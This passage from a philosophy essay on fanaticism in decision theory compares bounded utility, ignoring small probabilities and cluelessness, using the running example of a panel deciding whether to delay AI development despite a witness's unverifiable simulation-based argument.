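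The limit can even strengthen the witness's argument. Suppose the 10⁹ units are a good future that humanity will have unless the delay prevents it, and nothing else of value exists. The world's value is then already close to the ceiling, so one more unit would add almost nothing, while losing the future would reduce it to zero.

| Value that exists if nothing is lost | Utility of 1 more unit | Expected disutility of the witness's loss | Which consideration wins |
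|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 10⁻³ | Delay, by about 1,000 to 1 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | The witness's premise, by a billion to 1 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁵ | The witness's premise, by about 1,000 to 1 |

Tarsney uses this feature to argue that bounded utility doesn't fully avoid fanaticism. Someone who thinks humanity will probably survive and flourish is already near the ceiling in most of the cases they consider, so saving one more life would probably add little utility. They will therefore tend to prefer a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction to saving a life for certain.

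Uncertainty about the background changes the result again. Suppose the panel is almost sure that the 10¹² units exist, but allows a one-in-a-trillion chance that the universe is otherwise empty. In an empty universe the benefit of delay counts almost in full, so that chance contributes about 10⁻¹² in favour of delay. The total expected disutility of the witness's loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Delay therefore comes out ahead by about 500 to 1, but this is not reassuring, because the result depends on a possibility far less likely than the witness's premise.

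Beckstead and Thomas describe a society with the same problem. Life there is wonderful and, according to the records, always has been, but historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. The society can give everyone alive a modest benefit if the records are true, or only a few people a similar benefit if they are false. With a ceiling on the total, the second option may be better, because there is much room for improvement only if the past was horrible. Beckstead and Thomas also find it implausible that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could be trivial because things once went well in remote galaxies.

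### Limiting the difference the panel makes

An obvious fix is to ignore everything the decision can't affect and apply the limit only to the difference between imposing the delay and rejecting it. The 10¹² units in other galaxies then no longer count. Delay still makes things either better by 1 unit or worse by 10⁹, so the original calculation stands.

The repair has a price. Suppose three possible worlds are equally likely, and an option would change the total value of each as follows.

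| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without the option | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total with the option | 1,000 | 2,000 | −100 |
| Difference made | +1,000 | +1,000 | −2,100 |
| Utility of the difference | +500 | +500 | −677 |

The utilities of the differences average about +108, so under the rule the panel should take the option. But with or without the option, there is a one-in-three chance of a total of 1,000 and a one-in-three chance of 2,000. The option only changes the remaining total from 0 to −100. Following the rule therefore makes the overall prospects worse, which violates stochastic dominance. Tarsney also objects more generally that people should care how well things turn out, not how much of it was their doing.

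Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one decision. If a single decision loses 10⁹ units, the loss counts as 1,000. If a million separate decisions each lose 1,000 units, the total loss is the same, but each loss counts as 500, which makes 500 million in all. A panel could therefore make its losses look much smaller by treating many decisions as one.

The repair works for the panel's own problem, where nothing suggests that the loss would occur in an otherwise fortunate world. But anyone who adopts it must either accept that the same rule gives bad advice in other cases or explain why it applies only to this one.

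### Where to put the limit

The four axioms don't determine how high the limit should be. Kosonen's later essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* warns that if the limit is very high, bounded utility can still lead to verdicts that seem fanatical. If the panel raised *B* from 1,000 to ten million, the witness's loss would contribute about −10, and the panel should reject the delay.

A very low limit causes the opposite problem, because it gives ordinary disasters too little weight. In an earlier example, delay cut the risk of a 400-unit catastrophe from 5% to 4.5% and lost 1 unit because medicine arrived later, for a net gain of 1 unit. With *B* at 1,000, the catastrophe counts as only 286 units, and the net gain falls to about 0.45. With *B* at 100, the catastrophe counts as 80 units, and delay is no longer worthwhile even when the argument uses only premises that can be checked.

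On these figures, the panel can impose the delay if *B* is anywhere between about 400 and a million. That range is wide enough that the panel doesn't need to choose an exact number, but it does need a reason for its choice other than wanting to get rid of the witness. It could ask what chance of an unlimited disaster it would accept in return for 1 unit. An answer of one in a thousand implies a limit of about 1,000. But this limit only restates the panel's break-even probability, so the panel can't use the formula to decide what that probability should be.

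One possible defence is that a theory may contain some arbitrary features if it fits our judgements well enough. In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) compares building a theory to fitting a curve, where simplicity matters but an exception for extreme cases can justify making the theory less simple. This approach is reasonable, but it helps less when people disagree about the case in question, because those who find the witness persuasive would build a different theory to fit their judgements.

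### Refusing vast improvements

Wherever the ceiling is, outcomes close to it hardly differ in utility, however much they differ in value. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin flip that gives you 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You could raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, you should refuse. This example is more troubling than the devil's trades because the chance of winning stays at one half.

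A floor has stranger results. With *B* at 1,000, losing a million units for certain has a utility of −999. A gamble with a 99% chance of losing a billion and a 1% chance of losing nothing has an expected utility of −990, so the panel should prefer the gamble, even though its expected loss is 990 times as large. Kosonen gives a moral example in which the chance of one extra lollipop outweighs an equal chance of a huge number of additional unhappy lives.

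People who believe that value itself is limited can accept these results, because they deny that the extra years or losses matter much. People who limit only utility can't give that answer, because they agree that losing a billion units is a thousand times as bad as losing a million, yet they must treat the two losses as nearly the same.

### Worse for some and better for no one

Kosonen's main objection applies to theories that combine bounded utility with *total utilitarianism*, the view that one population is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. Total well-being has no obvious limit, because there could always be more people, so in these theories utility must level off as the total grows. Kosonen proves that any such theory violates *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that an option is better overall if it offers better prospects to some people and at least equally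 good prospects to everyone else.

The curve with *B* at 1,000 shows how this happens. Alice can choose a safe option or a risky one, and her choice affects nobody else. In one of two equally likely states, other people have good lives. In the other, their lives are neutral, meaning they add nothing to the total.

| | Others have good lives | Others have neutral lives |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being of everyone else | 1,000 | 0 |
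| Alice's well-being, safe option | 10 | 10 |
| Alice's well-being, risky option | 15 | 8 |
| Utility of the total, safe option | 502.5 | 9.9 |
| Utility of the total, risky option | 503.7 | 7.9 |

The risky option is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else. It gives her 11.5 units on average instead of 10, and it is still better for her if she applies the same curve to her own well-being. But the safe option is better according to the theory, because the average utility of the total is 256.2 for the safe option and 255.8 for the risky one. Alice's possible gain counts for less than her possible loss because it would come in the world where others are already doing well.

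A different curve would not help. Suppose Alice would take a bet that is equally likely to raise or lower her well-being by some fixed amount. For the theory to match her preference no matter how well off everyone else is, each equal increase in total well-being must add at least as much utility as the one before, so utility rises without limit. If she would rather refuse the bet, the same reasoning shows that utility falls without limit as the total falls.

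This result undermines one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if individual interests and the good of society both satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society's ranking satisfies a Pareto principle, then society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. That sum can grow without limit if the number of people can. Anyone who accepts both bounded utility and total utilitarianism must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's premises, and Kosonen's proof shows that it is the Pareto principle.

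Defenders of bounded utility can reply that competing theories have similar problems. Kosonen shows that ignoring small probabilities also violates ex ante Pareto, and notes that many theories violate it if a single person's utility can be unlimited. Average utilitarianism avoids this violation if each person's utility is bounded, but it sometimes implies that adding miserable people is better than adding happy ones. The result therefore counts against bounded utility, but it is a weak reason to choose one of these alternatives.

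### A limit that outcomes can reach

On the usual bounded scale, utility approaches the limit without reaching it, so a better outcome always counts for slightly more. Tarsney considers a variant called *compact expected utility*, in which some outcomes reach the limit. For example, every outcome at least as good as a trillion people living long, happy lives might have the maximum utility, and every outcome at least as bad as a trillion people living long, miserable lives might have the minimum. Differences beyond those points don't affect choices under risk.

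The variant comes closer to avoiding fanaticism. If an improvement is large enough to raise every possible outcome to the ceiling, no gamble can be better, however good its prize. But the panel's delay is worth only 1 unit, which is far too little to do that. Suppose the panel counted gains and losses in full up to 1,000 units and ignored anything beyond that. With 10¹² units already in existence, the total would be above the ceiling whatever the panel decided, so neither the benefit of delay nor the witness's loss would count.

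Compact expected utility also requires people to be indifferent between two certain outcomes past the limit, even when one is better. The only way to avoid this is to claim that there is a best possible outcome and a worst possible one. Tarsney thinks it would be backward to adopt that claim for the convenience of decision theorists, and he also finds the indifference implausible. He is right on both counts, since saving a life makes the world better however many other lives are going well.

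### Why defenders still accept a limit

Defenders of bounded utility can admit most of these problems and argue that unlimited utility is worse. Tarsney quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who argued that if a person's utility has no limit, some prize would be so good that the person should give up a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of the prize and death otherwise. Aumann thought this "about as hard to swallow as the idea of infinite utility".

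In the St Petersburg paradox, which Barrett attributes to fanaticism, a game is worth more than every prize it could pay. A limit on how much any outcome can count makes this impossible, so the paradox disappears.

A ceiling helps the panel most when a claim involves infinite stakes. If a witness claims that delay might anger a god or a simulator who can punish people forever, then on an unlimited scale even a tiny chance of that punishment outweighs every finite consideration. If the panel caps the difference its decision can make at 1,000 units, it can weigh the claim like any other. A one-in-a-million chance of eternal punishment then counts against delay by a thousandth of a unit.

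## Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A limit on utility shrinks the witness's loss without changing its probability. The panel can instead keep the loss at its full 10⁹ units and treat the one-in-a-million probability as zero, which is called *small-probability discounting*. A person who uses this method picks a threshold, sets every probability below it to zero, and then maximises expected utility as usual.

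### From Bernoulli to Monton

The idea is about as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the game, wrote in a 1714 letter quoted by Kosonen that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add a great deal to the expected winnings. A player who ignores any prize with a chance below one in a thousand counts only the first nine possible prizes. Each adds 1 unit to the expected winnings, so the total is about 9 units instead of infinite.

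Later writers suggested where to put the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought worried nobody. The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 under the name *Nicolausian discounting*. He suggested one in 2 quadrillion, and thinks the threshold can vary from person to person within reason. Nicholas Smith, another recent defender, claims only that people may rationally ignore small probabilities, not that they must.

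Under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, the panel ignores the witness's one-in-a-million probability and imposes the delay. Under Monton's, it must count the premise in full and reject the delay.

### Four versions of the rule

The rule is incomplete until someone specifies what the threshold applies to. Suppose an urn holds 95 white balls, 2 red, 2 blue and 1 gold. You can take 3 units for certain or draw a ball. You get nothing for white, 100 units for red or blue, and 1,000 for gold, so a draw has an expected value of 14 units. Suppose also that you ignore probabilities below 3%.

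You might drop improbable *outcomes* (prizes of a given size) or improbable *states* (the facts that determine the prize, here the colours). In *tail discounting*, you rank the outcomes from worst to best and cut off both ends, up to the threshold.

Tarsney adds *quantile discounting*, which ranks each of two options' outcomes from worst to best and compares them at each percentile. If the first option is better at no more than a small share of percentiles, and the second is better at more than some larger share, you choose the second, however much better the first is at the percentiles where it wins.

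| What you ignore | What remains | Value of a draw | Your choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All 100 balls | 14 | Draw |
| Outcomes below 3% | Everything except the gold ball, since the chance of winning 100 units is 4% | 400/99 ≈ 4.0 | Draw |
| States below 3% | Only the white balls | 0 | Take the 3 units |
| The best 3% and the worst 3% | 92 white balls and 2 that pay 100 units | 200/94 ≈ 2.1 | Take the 3 units |
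| Leads in no more than 3% of places | Everything, since drawing is ahead in 5% of places | 14, if you fall back on expected value | Draw |

Tail discounting can either remove the extreme outcomes or round them to the cut-off point. If you round them, the gold ball counts as 100 units, a draw is worth 5, and you should draw.

In the panel's original example, all four versions agree. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the panel ignores the witness's loss and imposes the delay.

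### Dividing one risk into many

A fixed threshold fails when every outcome's probability falls below it. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge maximum. With a maximum of 200,000, you can lose at most $1 and would win about $100,000 on average. Each outcome has a probability of about 1 in 200,000, so with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 you would ignore them all and have nothing left to evaluate. Pruss sympathises with the rule of ignoring small probabilities and uses the game to show that it needs an amendment.

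One amendment is to ignore only outcomes far less probable than the most probable one. This works for Pruss's game but can lead you to choose the worse of two tickets. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, ticket A pays $100 and ticket B pays $100 plus a random bonus of between $1 and $1 million. Neither pays anything on tails. B is clearly better, but each of its prizes has a chance of one in 2 million, far below the 50% chance of tails, so you would ignore them all, value B at nothing, and choose A.

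Another amendment is to ignore the least probable outcomes only until their probabilities add up to the threshold. You would then keep nearly all of B's prizes, but which outcomes count as least probable still depends on how finely you divide them.

People can divide risks over time just as easily. A 1-in-100 risk per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the panel would act on this risk if it planned for the century and ignore it if it decided minute by minute. Someone who considered the risk one ten-thousandth of a second at a time would ignore it even with Monton's threshold. Buffon's example has the same weakness, because a risk of one in 10,000 per day is about 3.6% per year, high enough that many 56-year-olds buy life insurance.

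### A hundred premises

Suppose the witness returns with a hundred separate premises, each with a probability of one in a million and each implying that delay would lose 10⁹ units. Every premise falls below the threshold of 10⁻⁵, but the chance that at least one is true is about 10⁻⁴, ten times the threshold. Together, they add an expected loss of about 100,000 units, and the panel should reject the delay.

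The panel should take them together, because it cares about losing 10⁹ units, not which premise would cause the loss. Kosonen discusses a similar solution, which treats outcomes with equal utility as a single outcome. The witness could avoid this by making each loss slightly different, so *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay that defends ignoring small probabilities, pools neighbouring outcomes first. With tail discounting, the panel doesn't need to decide which losses are close enough to pool. It cuts off the worst 10⁻⁵ of the distribution, leaving about nine-tenths of the combined probability.

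The same reasoning applies to risks spread over many people. Kosonen imagines someone firing a gun into the air at a celebration, which gives everyone a moment of excitement. If each of 180,000 people has a negligible 5-in-a-million chance of being hit, the chance that the bullet hits one of them is 90%. Anyone who applies the threshold to each person separately would still approve of the shot.

Combining premises is a mistake if they aren't separate. If all hundred depend on simulators who watch how fast we build AI, and the probability that such simulators exist is 2 in a million, then the premises' combined probability is at most 2 in a million, and the panel could ignore them all.

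### Where to put the threshold

Kosonen doubts that any threshold rules out all the objectionable choices and only those. Suppose someone ignores probabilities below Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion and places no upper limit on utility. At a probability just above the threshold, they must still give up any sure good for a large enough prize, which seems no better than doing so just below it. Beckstead and Thomas consider a vague boundary, which would make the change less abrupt, but the panel still wouldn't know where to put the boundary.

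A high threshold also conflicts with ordinary caution. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of about one in a million. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ would seem to make these precautions irrational, while a threshold low enough to allow them would also require the panel to consider the witness's premise. Defenders can reply that people should add up the risks they take repeatedly, such as driving without a seat belt. This is a good reply, and it still lets the panel ignore the witness if the panel expects to face such an argument only once.

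Drawing the line according to the quality of the evidence may be less arbitrary. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that people sometimes have good reason to round a tiny probability down to zero when their evidence is too coarse to determine it. The panel can use accident statistics to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but it knows nothing about simulators that would let it do the same. This explains why the panel might ignore the witness and still wear seat belts. But coarse evidence doesn't favour zero over one in a million, so the panel needs another reason to round down instead of up.

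Wherever the threshold is, discounters ignore differences below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that they will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and an equally likely but far worse one. In an earlier example, a fixed end date and a ban on renewal cut the expected loss from the panel's delay from 1,000 units to 10. If adopting these safeguards meant losing even a hundredth of a unit, a panel that ignored the loss from delay would reject them. It could use ignored outcomes to break ties, but that would favor the safeguards only if adopting them involved no loss.

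### Cibinel's dilemma

Pruss's game shows that discounters need a way to tell which small probabilities to ignore. *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting* (Cibinel 2023) argues that any precise procedure leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those discounters wanted to avoid or to circular preferences.

Tail discounting leads to fanatical verdicts when the loss might happen anyway. Suppose again that the chance of losing 10⁹ units is 10% without the delay and 10.0001% with it. Cutting off the worst 10⁻⁵ of each distribution leaves chances of 9.999% and 9.9991%. The difference is still one in a million, so the delay adds about 1,000 units to the expected loss and the panel must reject it.

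With quantile discounting, the panel can impose the delay, because rejecting it is better in only one place in a million. But quantile discounting leads to circular preferences like those in Tarsney's series of trades. Cibinel argues that varying the threshold with the context doesn't help, because one problem or the other returns.

Of the two, the circle is less of a problem for the panel, because at a threshold of 10⁻⁵ it needs at least 100,000 steps and the panel has only one decision to make.

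Quantile discounting can still fail to block the witness's argument if the panel is very uncertain about how much value exists outside its control. As in the argument about ancient Egypt, a spread of about a million units can be enough to make rejecting the delay stochastically dominant.

Whether the spread is that wide depends on how many lives a unit represents. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that uncertainty about the past welfare of humans and animals alone amounts to at least billions of human lives. If the 400-unit catastrophe in an earlier example would kill all 8 billion people alive, one unit represents 20 million lives. A spread of 10 billion lives is then 500 units, and the panel could still ignore the witness. Giving more weight to animals, or including possible aliens, could widen the spread so much that the panel could no longer ignore the witness.

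### Paying for something free

Kosonen compared several versions of the rule to find the most plausible. If you just drop improbable outcomes, a free ticket for a large lottery is worth the same as no ticket. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties fixes that case but not more complicated ones, such as the choice between tickets A and B, where there is no tie. Tail discounting avoids these problems, but a trader can still exploit people who use it.

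The trader relies on a probability that starts below the threshold and can later rise above it. Suppose your threshold is 10⁻⁵ and you hold a ticket with a 10% chance of becoming valid. A valid ticket pays 1,000 units, or you can exchange it for a 1-in-50,000 chance of 10⁹ units.

Today, the overall chance of winning the big prize is only 2 in a million, so you ignore it and prefer to keep your 10% chance of 1,000 units, which is worth 100. But you know that if the ticket becomes valid, the chance of the big prize will rise to 2 in 100,000. You will then stop ignoring it, value the exchange at 20,000 units, and make it. So you pay the trader 1 unit today to cancel the exchange, although you could have kept the 1,000 units for free by declining the exchange later.

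The panel could find itself in the same position. Suppose an astronomical survey has a 5% chance of raising the probability of the witness's premise to 2 in 100,000, and will otherwise rule the premise out. The panel's probability today is still one in a million, so it favours the delay, but it knows that the higher probability would change its mind. Even if the survey were free, the panel would sacrifice up to 0.05 units to avoid seeing the result.

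One solution is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan at the start and keeping to it even if you later prefer something else. You would then decline the exchange and have no reason to pay the trader. Tarsney objects that it is hard to see why your earlier preferences should override the ones you have when you choose, which are just as rational. The objection is weaker for a government panel, because institutions often bind themselves in advance. But if the survey raised the probability, a resolute panel would have to impose a delay that its own rule now required it to reject.

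### Knowing that there are no simulators

Another version, *knowledge-based discounting*, uses knowledge instead of a threshold. You first rule out everything you know to be false, then maximise expected utility over what is left. The philosopher Frank Hong has explored this approach. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists it separately from discounting small probabilities, because knowing that something won't happen is different from thinking it improbable. You may know that your car is where you parked it, although cars are sometimes stolen. Many philosophers deny that you know your lottery ticket will lose, even if it is much less likely to win than your car is to be stolen.

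This version handles Pascal's mugger well. You know a good deal about strangers who ask for money and nothing that suggests they have magic powers, so it is plausible that you know the mugger is lying.

It is harder to claim to know that there are no simulators, because no observation counts against a perfect simulation. Someone who follows Bostrom and gives the simulation hypothesis a credence of one third can hardly claim to know it is false.

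The panel might instead claim to know that a two-year delay won't change what any simulators do. But its only grounds are that the chance seems very small. Someone with a lottery ticket has the same grounds for believing it will lose, yet doesn't seem to know that it will. Some philosophers also think that knowledge requires better evidence when more is at stake. If so, the witness could undermine the panel's claim to knowledge just by naming a larger loss.

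Knowledge-based discounting is therefore more useful against invented threats than against serious arguments from premises nobody can check. It also leaves the panel and the witness disagreeing about what the panel knows, and no observation can settle that question.

### One safety researcher among many

Discounting small probabilities doesn't make AI risk negligible. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which is far above every proposed threshold. But a single researcher might change that probability by much less than a threshold amount.

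In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) argues that what matters is the probability that your action makes a difference, not p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, and a stranger offers to rig the toss so that everyone goes to heaven if you hand over your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging because the chance that your wallet makes any difference is minute. Thornley thinks people who work on AI safety have a much better chance of making a difference, partly because most of them are about four introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company.

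Suppose 10,000 researchers contribute equally to cutting the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4.5%. Each lowers it by 5 × 10⁻⁷. If they ignore probabilities below 10⁻⁵, each could decide that their own work makes no difference and quit. If they all did, the risk would return to 5%. Kosonen discusses cases like this, in which each person follows the rule and everyone does worse as a result. One remedy is for each researcher to consider the difference the whole group makes, though Kosonen finds problems with that too.

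The group could also do harm. In the discussion of Thornley's post, one reader observes that most people in AI safety seem to think some respected projects raise the risk, but disagree about which ones. Thornley agrees that researchers should consider the chance that they cause a catastrophe as well as the chance that they prevent one.

A researcher who slightly reduces a 5% risk would count that reduction in full under tail discounting, because a 5% risk extends far beyond the tail that she cuts off, but would ignore it under quantile discounting. This gives her a reason to prefer tail discounting if she wants to ignore small probabilities while still counting her own contribution. But then she can't ignore the witness's one in a million if the loss already has a substantial chance of happening without the delay.

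## When unverifiable arguments point in opposite directions

The panel would need neither a limit on utility nor a threshold for small probabilities if an equal and opposite argument offset the witness's. Suppose a second witness argues from another unverifiable premise that *rejecting* the delay would lose 10⁹ units. If the two arguments cancelled, the panel could ignore both and decide on the considerations it can check.

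### Many gods

The hope that such arguments cancel out goes back to the *many-gods objection* to Pascal's wager, which holds that different gods might reward opposite choices. Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way as Pascal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a "perverse master" who punishes people for betting on him. The boldest version of the objection holds that such gods defeat the wager if each has a probability above zero.

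Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, rejects this version of the objection. Imagine a draw from a million balls, of which one is white. One ticket wins on any black ball, the other only on the white one. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, yet the first is obviously better. Duncan makes the probabilities count by replacing infinity with a huge finite number, *H*. Believing is then better than not believing only if

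(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *f*,

where *p* is the probability of a god who rewards believers, *q* the probability of one who rewards unbelievers, and *f* what believers give up in this life. A god whom someone has just invented, with a probability barely above zero, hardly changes *p* − *q* and so cancels almost nothing.

Duncan still thinks a more modest objection defeats the wager. Scripture is weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. But if a god gave people too little evidence, rewarding them for withholding belief would be less unjust than shutting them out for it, which makes a god who rewards them a little more plausible. Duncan puts the probability of either god at a small fraction of 1% and doubts that anyone can judge which is slightly more likely. The wager then fails because nobody knows the sign of *p* − *q*.

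### Simulators who want it early, late or never

The same kind of argument can be made with simulators instead of gods. One kind of simulator might want superintelligence early and abandon worlds that stall, which counts against the panel's delay. Another might want it late and end worlds that hurry, which counts in favour of the delay. A third might never want it and end any world that builds it.

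The third kind also seems to favour delay, but less is at stake, because a two-year wait would gain only two years of life. A story can therefore support the opposite conclusion from the witness's story and still be far too weak to offset it.

Suppose the second witness does better, with a premise that has the same stakes as the first and a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁷. The value of the delay is then

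1 − (10⁻⁶ × 10⁹) + (9 × 10⁻⁷ × 10⁹) = 1 − 1,000 + 900 = −99.

Nine-tenths of the expected loss has gone, but the remaining 100 units still outweigh everything the panel could check. In Duncan's formula, *f* is 1 and *H* is 10⁹, so the checkable considerations decide the matter only if the two probabilities differ by less than 10⁻⁹, which means agreeing to within a tenth of one per cent. If the second premise had a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, the panel would impose the delay, but because of the second witness and not its own evidence.

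Hearing more witnesses would probably make this worse. Suppose 100 witnesses each offered a premise that counted for 1,000 units, and a coin toss decided which side each premise favoured. The difference between the two sides would average about 8,000 units. That is only 8% of the total, so most of the weight would cancel, but the amount left over would be larger than with a single witness.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

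Opposing arguments can cancel exactly in some cases. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays you both, and then other people, by a few seconds, which is enough to change which children they conceive. One of those children, or a descendant, may become a murderous dictator. Helping is therefore likely to have enormous actual consequences, and there is no reason to expect the good ones to balance the bad.

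The *expected* consequences do balance. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does, so these stories contribute nothing to the comparison, and you should help. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and doesn't consider it a problem.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which requires people to treat possibilities as equally likely when the evidence doesn't distinguish them. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. If you know only that someone will take a book from a shelf, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives a 50% chance of red, while dividing them into ten colours gives 10%. The philosopher James Lenman and many others therefore reject the principle. Greaves replies that hardly anyone can do without it, though it needs restrictions that nobody has yet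 worked out. For example, doctors who learn from medical trials usually rely on statistics that start by favouring no particular result. Greaves's reply is a good defence when two stories are exact mirror images, but a later discussion note, *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that Greaves's line between simple and complex cases can't be drawn.

*Complex cluelessness* arises when there are reasons to think one option would have systematically better long-run effects than another, reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria nets. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and the lack of a clear winner doesn't make the two conclusions equally likely,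 just as having two suspects in an unsolved murder doesn't make each of them 50% likely to be guilty.

The panel can use this distinction to sort its witnesses' arguments. If a witness claims that simulators punish panels that meet on a Tuesday, the panel can dismiss the claim, because it is just as plausible that they punish panels that don't. But a witness who says simulators stop once they have seen how superintelligence arises is guessing about the purpose of the experiment, and one who says they abandon stalled runs is partly guessing about the cost of computing. Nothing makes those two guesses equally probable, and certainly not to within a tenth of one per cent.

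### Credences with a range

Many philosophers think that people in this position should have *imprecise credences*, which means that a set of probability functions represents their beliefs instead of a single one. The set contains every function that the evidence doesn't rule out, so a person's credence in a claim may range from, say, 20% to 60%.

Suppose the panel keeps the probability of the first witness's premise at 10⁻⁶ but lets the probability of the second's range from 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The delay is then worth between −99 and +101 units. On the usual view, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability function in the set. Because this range crosses zero, neither option is better.

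The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to the delay would make it the better choice. But if new safety research added 10 units, the range would run from −89 to +111, which still crosses zero. The options are *incomparable*, and philosophers disagree about what someone may do in that case.

| Rule | What the panel may do |
|---|---|
| Maximality: an option is permissible unless another is better under every function | Either |
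| Restrictive rule: an option is permissible only if no other is better under any function | Neither |
| Supervaluational rule: an option is clearly permissible or impermissible only if all the functions agree | Unsettled for both options |
| Γ-maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Impose the delay, since its lowest value is −999 and the alternative's is −1,100 |

Greaves finds the third rule the most promising because it best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. Under maximality the panel could toss a coin, as it would between two equally good options. The fourth rule gives a definite answer by penalising whichever option has the vaguer risk, which is a poor reason to choose. If the first witness's probability were the vague one and the second's were fixed at 10⁻⁶, the panel would have to reject the delay under the same rule.

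### How far the problem reaches

Mogensen argues in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019) that incomparability affects even choices that look easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to grant the wish of a critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation, a bed-net charity, can save a child's life for about $4,500. Saving a life is better than granting a wish if all else is equal, but the donation may also change the risk of human extinction through its effects on population, economic growth and the environment. Even a minute change in that risk could matter more than the child's life, and nobody knows whether the donation would raise or lower it.

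Mogensen concludes that a reasonable set of probability functions includes some on which granting wishes does more good. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about doing the most good may then give to either charity. He expects the same result for other leading health charities, and he doubts that good evidence supports projects aimed directly at the far future. If he is right, the panel can have trouble even without witnesses, because the same argument applies to its 1 unit of checkable benefit as to the child's life.

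Mogensen admits he can't prove that credences must be so imprecise, and he appeals to an intuition he thinks most people share. One reader, in the discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, objects that we can't infer anything about other projects from uncertainty about bed nets, since each case depends on its own facts. The objection is fair against the general claim, but it doesn't help the panel, whose evidence about simulators is far worse than anyone's evidence about population growth. Greaves gives a different reason for calm, which is that most people decide what to study, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine without distress, even though nobody can weigh the reasons exactly.

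Maximality has problems of its own. Mogensen describes a pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga. The first pays $15 if some claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, and the second does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if your credence in the claim ranges from 10% to 90%, the expected value of each bet on its own ranges from −$7.50 to $12.50, so maximality allows you to refuse both and give up a certain $5.

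It also gives great weight to the most extreme function in the set. The online essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that no sharp line separates plausible probabilities from implausible ones. If the panel's range for the second premise started at 0.9989 × 10⁻⁶, the delay would be worth at least −0.1 units and the options would be incomparable. Raising the start to 0.9991 × 10⁻⁶ would make the delay worth at least 0.1 units, and the panel would have to impose it, even though nobody could defend one starting point over the other.

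In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) recommends replacing ranges with exact but *fragile* credences, which are best guesses that further inquiry could easily change. On this view, being clueless about something important is a reason to investigate it. That is sensible advice about population growth, which economists can study. But if the panel's best guess about the two witnesses gives −99 units, and no research on simulators is likely to improve that guess, the panel is left with the same guess.

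### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the panel has considered only arguments that someone has made, but it knows there must be others. Before Bostrom published his simulation argument in 2003, few people making decisions about technology could have taken it into account. *Unawareness* means not having thought of possibilities that matter to a decision, and people can know that they are unaware in this sense.

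One way to represent such possibilities is a *catchall*, a single proposition that stands for all of them, but its probability is hard to choose. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) reports that some philosophers of science would give the catchall no probability at all, not even an imprecise one. The paper considers this too extreme and suggests a wide range instead. Suppose the panel allows that unknown considerations could add or subtract up to 1,000 units of expected value. Then even if it knew both witnesses' probabilities exactly, the value of the delay would range from −1,099 to +901.

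The panel may have some idea which side the unknown possibilities favour. One member may notice that most of the known arguments favour delay and expect the undiscovered ones to do so too. Another may suspect that people have searched harder on that side. These are different kinds of reason with no agreed weights, so the cluelessness is complex. If the panel had no reason to expect the unknown possibilities to favour either side, the cluelessness would be simple and their expected effect would be zero.

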